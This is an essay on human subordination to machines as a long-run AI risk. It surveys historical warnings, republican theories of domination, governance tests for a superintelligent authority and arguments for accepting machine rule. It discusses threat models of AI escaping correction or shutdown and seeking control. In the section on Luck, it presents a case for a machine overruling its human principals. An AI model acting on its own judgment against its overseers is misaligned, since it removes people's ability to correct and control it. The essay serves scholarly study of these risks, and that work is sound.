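# Human subordination to machines as a long-run risk, and what today's researchers owe later generations

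## What subordination to machines means and where the worry comes from

Subordination to machines is a lasting condition in which machines, or people acting through machines, make the decisions that govern everyone else, and the people governed cannot in practice take those decisions back. Writers have discussed the prospect since the nineteenth century. Researchers now study it as one of the large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI), alongside human extinction and the collapse of civilization. It differs from both because people survive and may live well.

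Suppose that some generations from now, a country has no poverty. Automated systems competently run the farms, clinics and power grid, set taxes, assign housing and settle most disputes. The country still has a parliament, which one year votes to give the river towns more water and the capital less, but the allocation doesn't change. The members vote again, and it still doesn't change. Life remains comfortable, and after some years they stop holding votes of that kind.

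The vote could have had no effect for several reasons. Perhaps an AI system controls the pumps, the doors of the pumping stations and its own software, and nobody has the means to remove it. Or perhaps engineers could shut the system down the same afternoon and parliament has the legal authority to order it, but cannot use that authority because the system also schedules food deliveries and hospital shifts. Nobody alive has ever done those jobs by hand, and a shutdown would kill people within the week. Or perhaps the machines follow orders, but the orders come from a small council that holds the passwords and wants to keep the water at its current level. The towns would then live under domination in the sense of the philosopher Philip Pettit, subject to a power that could interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it ever does.

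A family in the river towns might not be able to tell whether they live with a system no one can remove, a deep reliance on machines, or rule by a few people through machines. Each needs a different remedy. A better off switch would not help towns whose rulers control it, and breaking up the council's ownership would not restore skills that everyone has lost, such as how to run a hospital. The arrangements can also combine, as when a ruling council relies on its machines until it cannot overrule them either.

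### Whether people could take the decision back

People often hand over decisions without ending up in this position. An autopilot flies most of a long flight, but the pilot can disengage it. A central bank sets interest rates without asking the voters. Legislators gave it that independence so that they could not pressure it from month to month, but they can still rewrite its statute and appoint new governors. The central bank is the more useful comparison because taking the decision back is deliberately slow and difficult, but still possible. These cases differ from the country above in contestability, the practical ability of those governed to challenge, stop or reverse a decision. The ability has to be practical because the parliament in the example may still have all its legal powers. By the same test, an autopilot would become a problem once pilots had lost the skill to fly without it,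 even if they could still disengage it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how safeguards against AI catastrophe might fail, calls the extreme form of subordination to machines "permanent human disempowerment". In this condition, humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines does not meet the definition, nor does a temporary handover or interruption of control. Meaningful influence requires that people can, through their institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but it does not require them to supervise every action.

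Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two losses apart with some notation. H(t) stands for effective human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is a conditional probability:

Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of agency | F)

where F is some specified hazardous process involving AI. A country that gave an emergency system full powers for one bad winter would have a low H during those months and could have a high Q, because the means of return are intact. Neither number shows that a loss is permanent. H describes the present state, on a scale that nobody has calibrated, and Q expresses uncertainty about what will follow. To call a loss permanent, one has to explain why restoration would stay out of reach, and a long stretch without recovery is not enough. That is a heavy burden of proof, and it is a reason to keep "subordination" as the wider term. A condition that lasts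 for six generations and then ends is bad enough for the six generations.

The definition is an awkward fit for the arrangement in which a few people rule through machines, because it concerns humanity's influence, and part of humanity still has a great deal of it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Read strictly, the definition might not count a world under the command of five owners as disempowered. But both losses are complete for everybody except the five, so it seems reasonable to count such a world as subordination whether or not it meets the definition.

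Extinction, which means that no living human remains, is easier to distinguish from disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that large, healthy populations could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster with an enormous death toll could leave its survivors free to rebuild. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. In the gradual route they sketch, people transfer important authority to AI systems, their own agency erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that people delegate a great deal to machines supports the first step but does not settle whether the last will follow.

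Three more terms come from AI research. Superintelligence, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar with a 2014 book, means an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field of thought. Subordination does not strictly require it, since more limited systems can also escape adequate control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what somebody wants it to pursue, so one has to specify whose wishes are meant. In the council example, the machines are very well aligned with the council's wishes. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter. This can happen without a hostile machine. Control over resources is useful for many objectives, so a capable system might seek it while pursuing some other goal, though Sienicki and Sienicki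 add that this does not mean every capable system must.

### From Butler to Minsky

The worry is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind. He raised the subject in an 1863 article, "Darwin among the Machines", and returned to it in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872. His prediction became the reference point for later writers.

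One of them was the mathematician Alan Turing, in a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme. His *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) disputes the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. Turing expected resistance from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He also thought that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler's novel describes. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article about such alarms, quotes him as calling these machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote". Turing explained why machines might pull ahead but said very little about how people would lose the power to stop them.

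Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that learn from past games escape the full control of their makers. He rejected the inference that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it that its makers did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games, adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, rejected Wiener's conclusion in print the same year.

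Wiener's main argument concerns speed. Machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so even if people can in principle understand anything a machine does, they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. To correct a machine, an operator needs a way to change its course and timely feedback that the course is wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Likewise, he wrote, when a machine handles data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

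Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, an early statement of what is now called the alignment problem. A large part of the argument's strength is that it holds even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators and does not resist them. But it depends on the machine's action being "irrevocable", in Wiener's word, as well as fast. If people can undo the effects, a fast machine escapes correction only for a while. The factory owner is ruined, but somebody else can buy the factory and turn the machines down. For an uncorrected action to lead to lasting subordination, either its effects must accumulate or the machine must stay in charge after its operators have understood the mistake.

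Wiener also drew an analogy with slavery. Owners want a slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also subservient. He held that a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He supposed that a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master must often have directed the master's actions. This is conjecture about ancient households, and it is much weaker than the argument from speed.

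The safeguard he proposed was that human understanding of machines should grow in step with their performance. Sienicki and Sienicki express much the same thought as a difference,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap G widens. They attach two cautions. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and the trend in the gap does not settle whether people are safe, because a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin while a constant one may already be too large.

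Wiener also argued that science develops so slowly compared with a human life that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can barely judge where it leads. He thought scientists should still try to imagine where it leads, and he called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

By 1964 Wiener's emphasis had shifted to the people who rely on machines. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he answered that the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness". People who worship gadgets or avoid making decisions, he argued, let the machine decide even how it should be used. He said robots taking over the earth were science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he would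 call the result suicide, not assassination. Wiener was describing deep reliance, and he held humans responsible for it. He did not think people could go back to a world without that option, because nobody can destroy the knowledge that computers are there to be used.

According to Darrach (1970), Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." This much-quoted remark appeared in Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, in the 20 November 1970 issue of Life magazine. The article also describes a visit to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll up it and push a block off the top.

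The quotation about pets needs some care because it rests on a journalist's report of a conversation. Darrach's article gets Turing's first name wrong, and it also reports that Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The doubt about control was certainly Minsky's, since he expressed it under his own name in 1966, in a more guarded piece that Scientific American has reprinted. He left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", adding "assuming that we would want to", and was sure only that the presence of superior minds would utterly change human activities and aspirations.

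In a less famous but more useful passage of the article, Darrach asked why people could not simply unplug a computer that got out of hand. Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would then have the United States at their mercy. The first reason is the same predicament the parliament faced in its water vote. The second is rivalry, which can make a shutdown too dangerous even for a country that could survive it at home. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. Darrach thought the dependence was already irreversible in 1970. He listed the telephone network, the power grid, the airlines, the mail and food distribution among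 the services that would face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers.

### Robots that might enslave people

When roboticists began to develop an ethics for their field in the 2000s, they mostly put this older question aside. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and the European Robotics Research Network later funded a project to map the subject, with contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a 2006 paper summarising the results, Veruggio notes that rebellious automata recur in European literature but are absent from Japanese mythology, where machines are always friendly. The contributors limited themselves to developments they could foresee within about a decade. They considered it premature to examine robot consciousness or free will, and so also left out the reverse question of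 whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves.

Only a modest and fairly concrete version of the worry remains in the roadmap. Veruggio lists a "feeling of subordination towards robots" among the psychological problems of living with humanoids, alongside panic and confusion between the real and the artificial. People could have this feeling without being subordinate, and the reverse is also possible. The next item on the list is closer to actual subordination. Well before any robot becomes a conscious agent, humanoids could serve as an extraordinary tool for controlling human beings, though the rulers would still be people. To guard against loss of control, the roadmap recommends that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever they cannot guarantee its correct behaviour.

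In *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI*, Torresen (2018) raises the old question of whether robots might try to enslave humans once they understand that they are superior to us. Torresen answers in one sentence that we are far from the worst scenarios of books and films but have reason to be alert. The review then turns to robots that injure people by accident, intruders who steal a household robot's recordings, and burglars who reprogram one. The answer is brief, given that the review also cites a survey of AI researchers, published in 2016, in which respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

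Some of the brevity reflects Torresen's view that misuse of technology is probably a far greater danger than technology getting out of control by itself. The evidence is historical, chiefly computer viruses and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which Torresen attributed to human and mechanical failure rather than to the control systems. None of those cases involved a machine that could plan, so they are weak evidence about machines that can. Torresen also discussed the loss of human skills. As machines do more of the making, remembering and deciding, people practise these skills less and would find it hard to take over if the technology failed. Torresen therefore recommended that people keep practising them, so that they remain competent to judge what automatic systems decide.

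## The case that even a kind machine ruler would leave people unfree

Minsky's remark about pets leaves open whether the owners would be kind. Many writers who worry about superintelligence have concentrated on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system keeps caring about human interests, even after it changes itself. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if this problem were completely solved. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that a people that lives well only because its machines wish it well lives in slavery.

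Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence may well come and that it will be friendly, though he admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether it will come. His case depends on Philip Pettit's account of freedom being right.

### What makes power dominating

Isaiah Berlin gave the name "negative liberty" to the familiar idea that people are free so long as nobody obstructs them. Pettit is the leading modern defender of a rival, republican idea of freedom, so called after the Roman republic. His standard example is a slave whose master lets him do as he likes. Nobody obstructs the slave, but he acts only by his master's leave. In 1997 Pettit set three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that

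1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would bear on choices that the other could make.

In the technical sense used here, power is arbitrary when its holder can use it or not as it pleases, and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) retells Pettit's case of a person who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only a day after he asks. If a software assistant took the friend's place, it could interfere with a choice that belongs to its owner, whether to have a drink. But the interference would not be arbitrary, because he wrote the rule and could switch the assistant off.

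An elected government interferes far more, taxing people, fining them and locking some of them up. On Pettit's view it need not dominate them, because they can contest what it does in the courts, on the streets and at elections, and can overthrow it if all that fails. Real governments meet this standard imperfectly, and Simpson doubts that one citizen's tiny share of influence amounts to control. Still, a government that ignores people meets resistance that doesn't depend on its own will.

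All three conditions hold for a benevolent superintelligence. It could interfere in almost any choice a person makes. It would respect people's interests, perhaps better than any government has, but nothing would force it to. Sparrow takes this last claim from the literature he is criticising, where he finds it "an article of faith" that a superintelligence could outwit human attempts to limit its power. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because if people could keep machines more capable than themselves correctable, a superintelligence would be like the assistant with the key.

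### Goodwill, consultation and built-in friendliness

Sparrow rejects the objection that a friendly machine would leave people free because it would interfere only for their good. A benevolent dictator who does the same is still a dictator, Sparrow says, because his subjects have liberty only as long as he wants them to have it. Pettit holds the same about human masters, arguing that freedom requires independence even from the goodwill of others.

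Sparrow considers an arrangement in which people deliberate about what they want and the AI carries it out, as an executive serves a legislature. He concedes that the idea has some merit, but objects that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". The ruler must listen to reasons and justify its acts in terms that the governed accept, and if they remain unconvinced, their refusal must actually stop it. A consultative superintelligence might listen perfectly without giving people the power to stop it. In the country with the river towns, it could attend every debate on the water supply and answer every speech without changing the allocation.

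Some versions of the Friendly AI problem require a guarantee that the system will start out wanting to serve people and never want to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that people remain subject to such a machine's will if it could harm them should it want to. Freedom would require a machine that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He is unsure whether such a thing would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixed motives also carry a risk, because they would stay locked in even if the machine's settled idea of people's interests came to differ from their own.

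Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough check for domination: whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that staring into its security cameras will reassure nobody. More seriously, he argues that people would have a strong incentive to flatter the machine, much as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and that it is hard to plan a life while guessing how a superior will react.

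Sparrow treats the test mainly as a gauge of whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships correctly. That assumption looks shaky over several generations, because people who had grown up under comfortable machine rule might face the cameras cheerfully. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, offer a version that handles this better. For them the test sets how much protection is enough, since total protection is impossible. A person needs enough to have no reason for fear or deference that comes from the other party's power to interfere, and even cheerful people can have such a reason without feeling it.

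### Whether anybody is free by this standard

Simpson objects that by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of them strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. If one master is looking for an accomplice and the other two refuse out of kindness, the slave clearly depends on their kindness. Simpson argues that if all three are kind, the slave still lives by their permission and would still be wise to stay in their favor. Only one master's intentions have changed, and Pettit holds that the good intentions of the powerful do not make anyone free.

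Everyone who lives in society is in much the same position, since a few neighbours could always gang up on any one person. Pettit relies on the state to prevent this, and on the people to restrain the state by being ready to resist it, if necessary by revolution. But no citizen can make a revolution alone, so this power belongs to people who have not yet joined forces, as it does with the three kind masters. If such people do hold power, everyone is dominated by their neighbours, and if they don't, nothing restrains the state and it dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that Pettit must drop the demand for outside checks and accept that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, makes a parallel complaint about a related theory, that once the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, unfreedom is everywhere.

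This matters for Sparrow's argument because, if the self-restraint of neighbours is enough to make a person free, a defender of machine rule can ask why a machine's self-restraint is not enough.

Lovett and Pettit answer by separating people who might one day act together from people who already can. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of people who could overpower her in pairs. Two of them who want to attack her can't do it together until each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a plan, such as a time and a place. In a healthy society, sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky, so people rarely gain that shared knowledge. But a Black customer who entered a white café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century faced people who all already knew that if one of them told him to leave, the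 others would back it up. Lovett and Pettit agree that those people dominated him whether or not anyone spoke.

The same conditions explain how a people could check its government without threatening individual citizens. Where protesters can count on civic groups and shared norms for support against an unconstitutional government, anyone who tries to raise a mob against a neighbour is likely to meet opposition.

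The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters, who could quickly agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but say he fears a power they may soon form and do not yet have. That is a fine distinction for a theory on which a slave with a single master is unfree even if the master is very unlikely to change his mind. Simpson answered them in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

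Whoever is right about neighbours, a single superintelligence is different because it needs no accomplice or meeting place, so the defence that protects the jogger would not protect the people it rules. Human beings are also vulnerable to one another. Simpson quotes Hobbes's observation that the weakest can kill the strongest by joining with others, and adds that this makes kings and generals vulnerable too. No human coalition would be strong enough to threaten a superintelligence of the kind Sparrow describes. Simpson makes a good case that any free life involves some reliance on other people's goodwill, but it doesn't follow that people can be free while relying entirely on a party that has nothing to fear from them.

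### A machine that could never want to harm anyone

Simpson also mentions a thought experiment by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, about a giant with overwhelming power who lives alone, forages, meditates and bothers nobody. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the people around him without reducing their freedom. Simpson notes that republican freedom could survive if there were no such giants, or if the state could protect people from one, as in Lilliput. A friendly superintelligence would be a giant that no state could restrain, and unlike Kramer's giant it would also govern.

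Suppose a machine ruler were built so that it could never want to do harm. Whether it would still dominate people depends on which of Pettit's formulations one uses. Under the 1997 wording, power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow people's interests as they see them. A machine whose construction did force this would arguably not dominate anyone. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) summarises the later view as holding that people are free insofar as no other agent has a power of uncontrolled interference over them. On that view, the people affected have to set the terms themselves. Simpson notes that Pettit allows one exception, for an inner check that removes an option, as a phobia does, rather than only making it unattractive, as a moral conviction does. So a machine that was incapable of harming people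 might pass even the later test, while one that was merely very reliable would fail it.

The republican argument therefore doesn't cover the case in which the engineers have done their work best. People could escape domination in this sense and remain subordinate. If the machine's fixed idea of human interests came from its builders, the builders' great-grandchildren would live under terms that they had never set and could not revise, like heirs to a constitution with no amending clause. They would not be living at anyone's whim, but they would still be unable to take a decision back.

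Another way to rescue Sparrow's conclusion is to say that the real wrong in the master's household is unequal status and has little to do with freedom. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues this, and Simpson finds it convincing. People could then object to being pets even if pets can be free. This may not help much, though, because according to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable when the powerful are resolutely disposed not to use their power. A well-built machine might have that disposition, but only if it mostly left people alone, since a machine that sets taxes and assigns housing uses its power every day.

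### Six tests of authority

Sparrow's ruler has no legal limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more constrained ruler, a superintelligent system with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Elected bodies keep every other power, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and rejects any proposal that fails even one. Each test is first tried on a human institution to show that it is workable.

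| Test | What it requires | Human comparison | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons given for power over them | Risk-scoring software in criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and penalise it | Central banks | Unsolved; depends largely on technical progress |
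| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better institutions might repair it |
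| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might repair it |

Relying on one system for a vital job weakens resilience because it creates a single point of failure. Several systems that check one another might fix this. Subsidiarity fails because there is always a case for widening the mandate of a system that does everything better. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and be given approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Or its role might spread because the borders between policy areas are vague. Rost proposes a remedy for each: constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries.

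The human precedent for subsidiarity is not encouraging. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU regulation on the right to collective action overstepped the EU's role. The European Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of political support among the member governments. The procedure had required the Commission only to review the proposal. Rost also concedes that any limit would have to hold against an agent that could show that crossing it would do good. The claim that subsidiarity "might repair" the problem therefore seems optimistic.

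The failure on legitimacy, for Rost, is that people could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it. He expects this because its advantage as a ruler would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. *State v. Loomis* (2016) involved a different problem, which disclosure could fix. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided that they received warnings about its limitations. Nobody outside the company could see how the program reached its scores, because the developer claimed a trade secret.

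Citizens might instead judge such a ruler by results, as they judge a central bank by inflation. Rost regards this as the most promising route, but cautions that the system could influence the figures used to assess it and might be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people care about.

The usual republican remedies for domination would not work on a machine ruler. When an institution dominates people, reformers narrow its mandate or replace its officials. A machine ruler's domination would come from the gap between its abilities and people's, which would remain after any reform.

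Perhaps Rost's most useful finding is that the safeguards can all weaken at once. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature, so a weakness in one check doesn't undermine the others. But each check works only if the overseers can judge for themselves how well the bank is doing. If they lose that ability, every check weakens, including those that look sound on paper. Rost thinks this already applies wherever systems improve faster than the tools for understanding them, even without superintelligence.

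The result may have been inevitable. The tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow what their rulers do, and Rost applies them to a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for human institutions. This is only a partial answer, since tests can distinguish well among human institutions even if an incomprehensible ruler is certain to fail them. Rost's better answer is that the failure exposes an assumption that theorists never had to state, namely that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The verdict could also change if a superintelligence's reasoning proved to be merely hidden and researchers learned to read it, because the failure on legitimacy would then become an engineering problem. Rost leaves that possibility open, and declares a competing interest as director of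 an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

### Domination by present systems

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the republican diagnosis already fits the algorithms behind online advertising and social media. He applies Pettit's conditions to a set of cases. In one, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has obstructed him, yet he changes his behaviour to suit a system he has no say over. In another, teenagers adjust their friendships to Snapchat's ranking of their friends. Hamilton also cites an experiment in which Facebook made users' feeds more positive or more negative, and their own posts shifted in the same direction.

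The political cases are more serious. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, and the company had to decide whether to block the material. X censored some content at the request of Turkey's leaders before an important election. OpenAI ended a candidate's attempt to run a chatbot for mayor by cutting off his access to its service. In each case, a company's executives made a decision for a political community that could not hold them to account.

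Hamilton acknowledges recent research that allays some fears about social media's effects, including radicalisation, but replies that the power to influence people compromises their freedom whether or not anyone uses it. This is consistent with Pettit, but it makes the charge of unfreedom very easy to prove. Hamilton accepts that the charge would also apply to newspapers and television, which revives Carter's worry that unfreedom is everywhere. The ring shopper is also a weak example of a slave, because one click is enough to escape the advertisements.

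It is also unclear who the master is. Hamilton sometimes names the algorithms and sometimes the companies. He discusses a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who hold that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will, and that government by algorithm could reduce domination because decisions would no longer depend on officials' discretion and moods. But they add that citizens must be able to challenge the results and have equal influence over the people in charge, or the algorithm will transmit its creators' will. Present systems seem better described as transmitting their creators' will, which makes the companies the ones who dominate.

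Hamilton's remedy is antipower, Pettit's term for giving the weaker party some reciprocal control. Users already have a little of it through settings that stop apps from tracking them. Hamilton wants platforms to explain their recommendations and let people override them. Because the companies operate across borders, he also wants institutions above the nation state. The European Union has passed laws that limit the companies' use of data and require them to police content. These are signs that people can still take the decisions back, so Hamilton is describing domination but not lasting subordination.

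### People who are only cared for

The legal scholar John Danaher has a different worry, which does not depend on anyone's power to interfere. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, he distinguishes moral agents, who act and answer for what they do, from moral patients, to whom others owe care. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Danaher argues that robots will make people less able and willing to act as responsible agents, and so turn them into patients. He thinks this would undermine modern liberal democracies, whose values presuppose people who can and will take responsibility.

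Danaher's argument needs less speculation than Sparrow's about how intelligent machines will become. People could lose the habit of acting while every machine still had a working off switch, a case in which Sparrow would see no domination. But Danaher, unlike Sparrow, has to show that people will actually change. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, objects that Danaher gives too little support for two assumptions: that AI will be friendly and not simply destroy humanity, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much for motivation and decisions in their own lives. A discussion of kind machines can take the first for granted. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and only evidence about how people live with capable machines could settle it.

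If Danaher is right, passivity would also weaken the safeguard republicans rely on. Lovett and Pettit say a people can restrain its government only if anyone who protests can expect others to join in. They doubt protesters can expect this in democracies whose citizens are too comfortable and indifferent to care about abuses. A kind machine ruler would have the means to keep people that comfortable.

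## The case for accepting machine rule or machine successors

Some people would accept the position that Sparrow warns against. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. The philosophical arguments for accepting machine rule, or even machine successors, rest instead on the claim that other things can matter more than having no master, such as preventing an atrocity, governing well or filling the future with better lives.

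### If God would be a master too

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to another being of great power and goodwill. He reduces the argument to three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

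The same argument, applied to God instead of a superintelligence, implies that people should not want God to exist, however good God may be. Luck expects this to trouble "pro-theists", who would like there to be a God whether or not they believe in one. They must either find a relevant difference between God and the machine or give up a premise.

Luck finds nothing in Sparrow's own reasons that separates rule by God from rule by a benevolent machine. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. On Swinburne's view, such a God is also perfectly good, because God always knows the best action and no irrational influence prevents it. But on Sparrow's view, God's goodness would not make people free, just as a kind dictator's does not, because nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow also doubts that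 a machine unable to want harm would be an agent. But a perfectly good God could not want evil either, and Luck points out that philosophers don't usually think this makes God any less of an agent.

So Luck gives up the first premise, at least as it stands. He imagines two futures that begin the same way. Humanity develops a friendly superintelligence and uses it to create technologies that transform human life. Despite the machine's efforts, these technologies make people decadent, and their strange new desires slowly corrupt them. To protect their endless luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests, and it prevents the attack.

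The machine that stops the attack dominates people, yet Luck thinks a future with it is plainly better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while still allowing for a ruler that would interfere only when interfering was right. A parent who scolds a child a little too harshly does wrong, but not enough to justify restricting his freedom to raise the child, whereas interfering is right when a parent burns a child with a cigarette.

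Luck finds support for this idea in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because avoiding domination would mean removing every chance for parents to use their power against their children's interests with impunity. Doing so would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy, which she argues matter more to a child. She concludes that parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can, which is roughly what Luck would ask of a superintelligence.

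Luck admits that the comparison has a weakness, because children's limited mental abilities can justify power over them that nobody may hold over adults. He mentions that someone might call humanity too immature to govern itself beside such a machine, but he doesn't argue for this. Parents' authority also ends when their children grow up, whereas people would never outgrow the authority of a machine that stayed ahead of them.

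The story about the aliens also supports much less than government by machine. The attack would harm others, and most people already accept that somebody may use force to prevent mass murder. A machine could have the power to stop such attacks and still leave people to run their own affairs, even if they run them badly. The story gives no reason to let a machine set taxes or decide how much water the river towns receive. In some versions, the machine wouldn't even need the power to overrule people, because it could prevent the attack by refusing to help.

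The more serious difficulty is knowing whether a machine ruler is good. Swinburne's God is good by definition, so anyone who wants that God to exist wants a good ruler, but engineers who try to build a good ruler might fail. The people in Luck's story had persuaded themselves that their attack was necessary, and a machine could give them the same explanation whether it overruled them for a good reason or a bad one. If people could not independently check its record, as Rost argues, they could not confirm that it met Luck's standard. Believers who trust God take a similar risk, but they don't have to decide whether to create the ruler they trust.

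Luck isn't "particularly confident" that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to rule, and he allows that creating one may be very bad. He claims only that if it is bad, the loss of freedom won't be the reason, provided the right kind of agent causes that loss. Even this seems slightly too strong, because Luck himself weighs freedom against the harm that interference prevents, which means losing freedom is still bad even when preventing the harm justifies it.

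### Rule by those who know best

Guardianship is rule by those held to know best, without the consent or control of the governed. Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. The modern case for it holds that political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, so a machine that reliably produced better outcomes than any parliament would have a better claim to rule. Rost considers this the strongest defence of AI government, and notes that it naturally extends the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that voters' incompetence justifies restricting their part in politics.

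The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to judge rulers by their results. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. A ship's captain has good reason to obey a harbour pilot without understanding the pilot's reasoning, as long as he can see that the ships the pilot guides arrive safely.

The political theorist Robert Dahl made what Rost calls the most sustained modern case against guardianship. Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than is practically possible, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the required competence. These objections are largely based on observations of human beings. People who claim to know best have usually known less than they thought, and power has tempted them to serve themselves. Rost notes that a superintelligence might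 escape part of this criticism, because it might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have.

A machine ruler would certainly know more about rainfall, pumps and the spread of disease, but it is less clear whether it would know more about what a government should aim at. In a dry year, for example, someone has to decide how much comfort the capital should give up so that the river towns can keep their orchards. Better forecasts help, but they don't settle the matter unless there is a correct answer that a better mind could find, and philosophers disagree about whether such answers exist.

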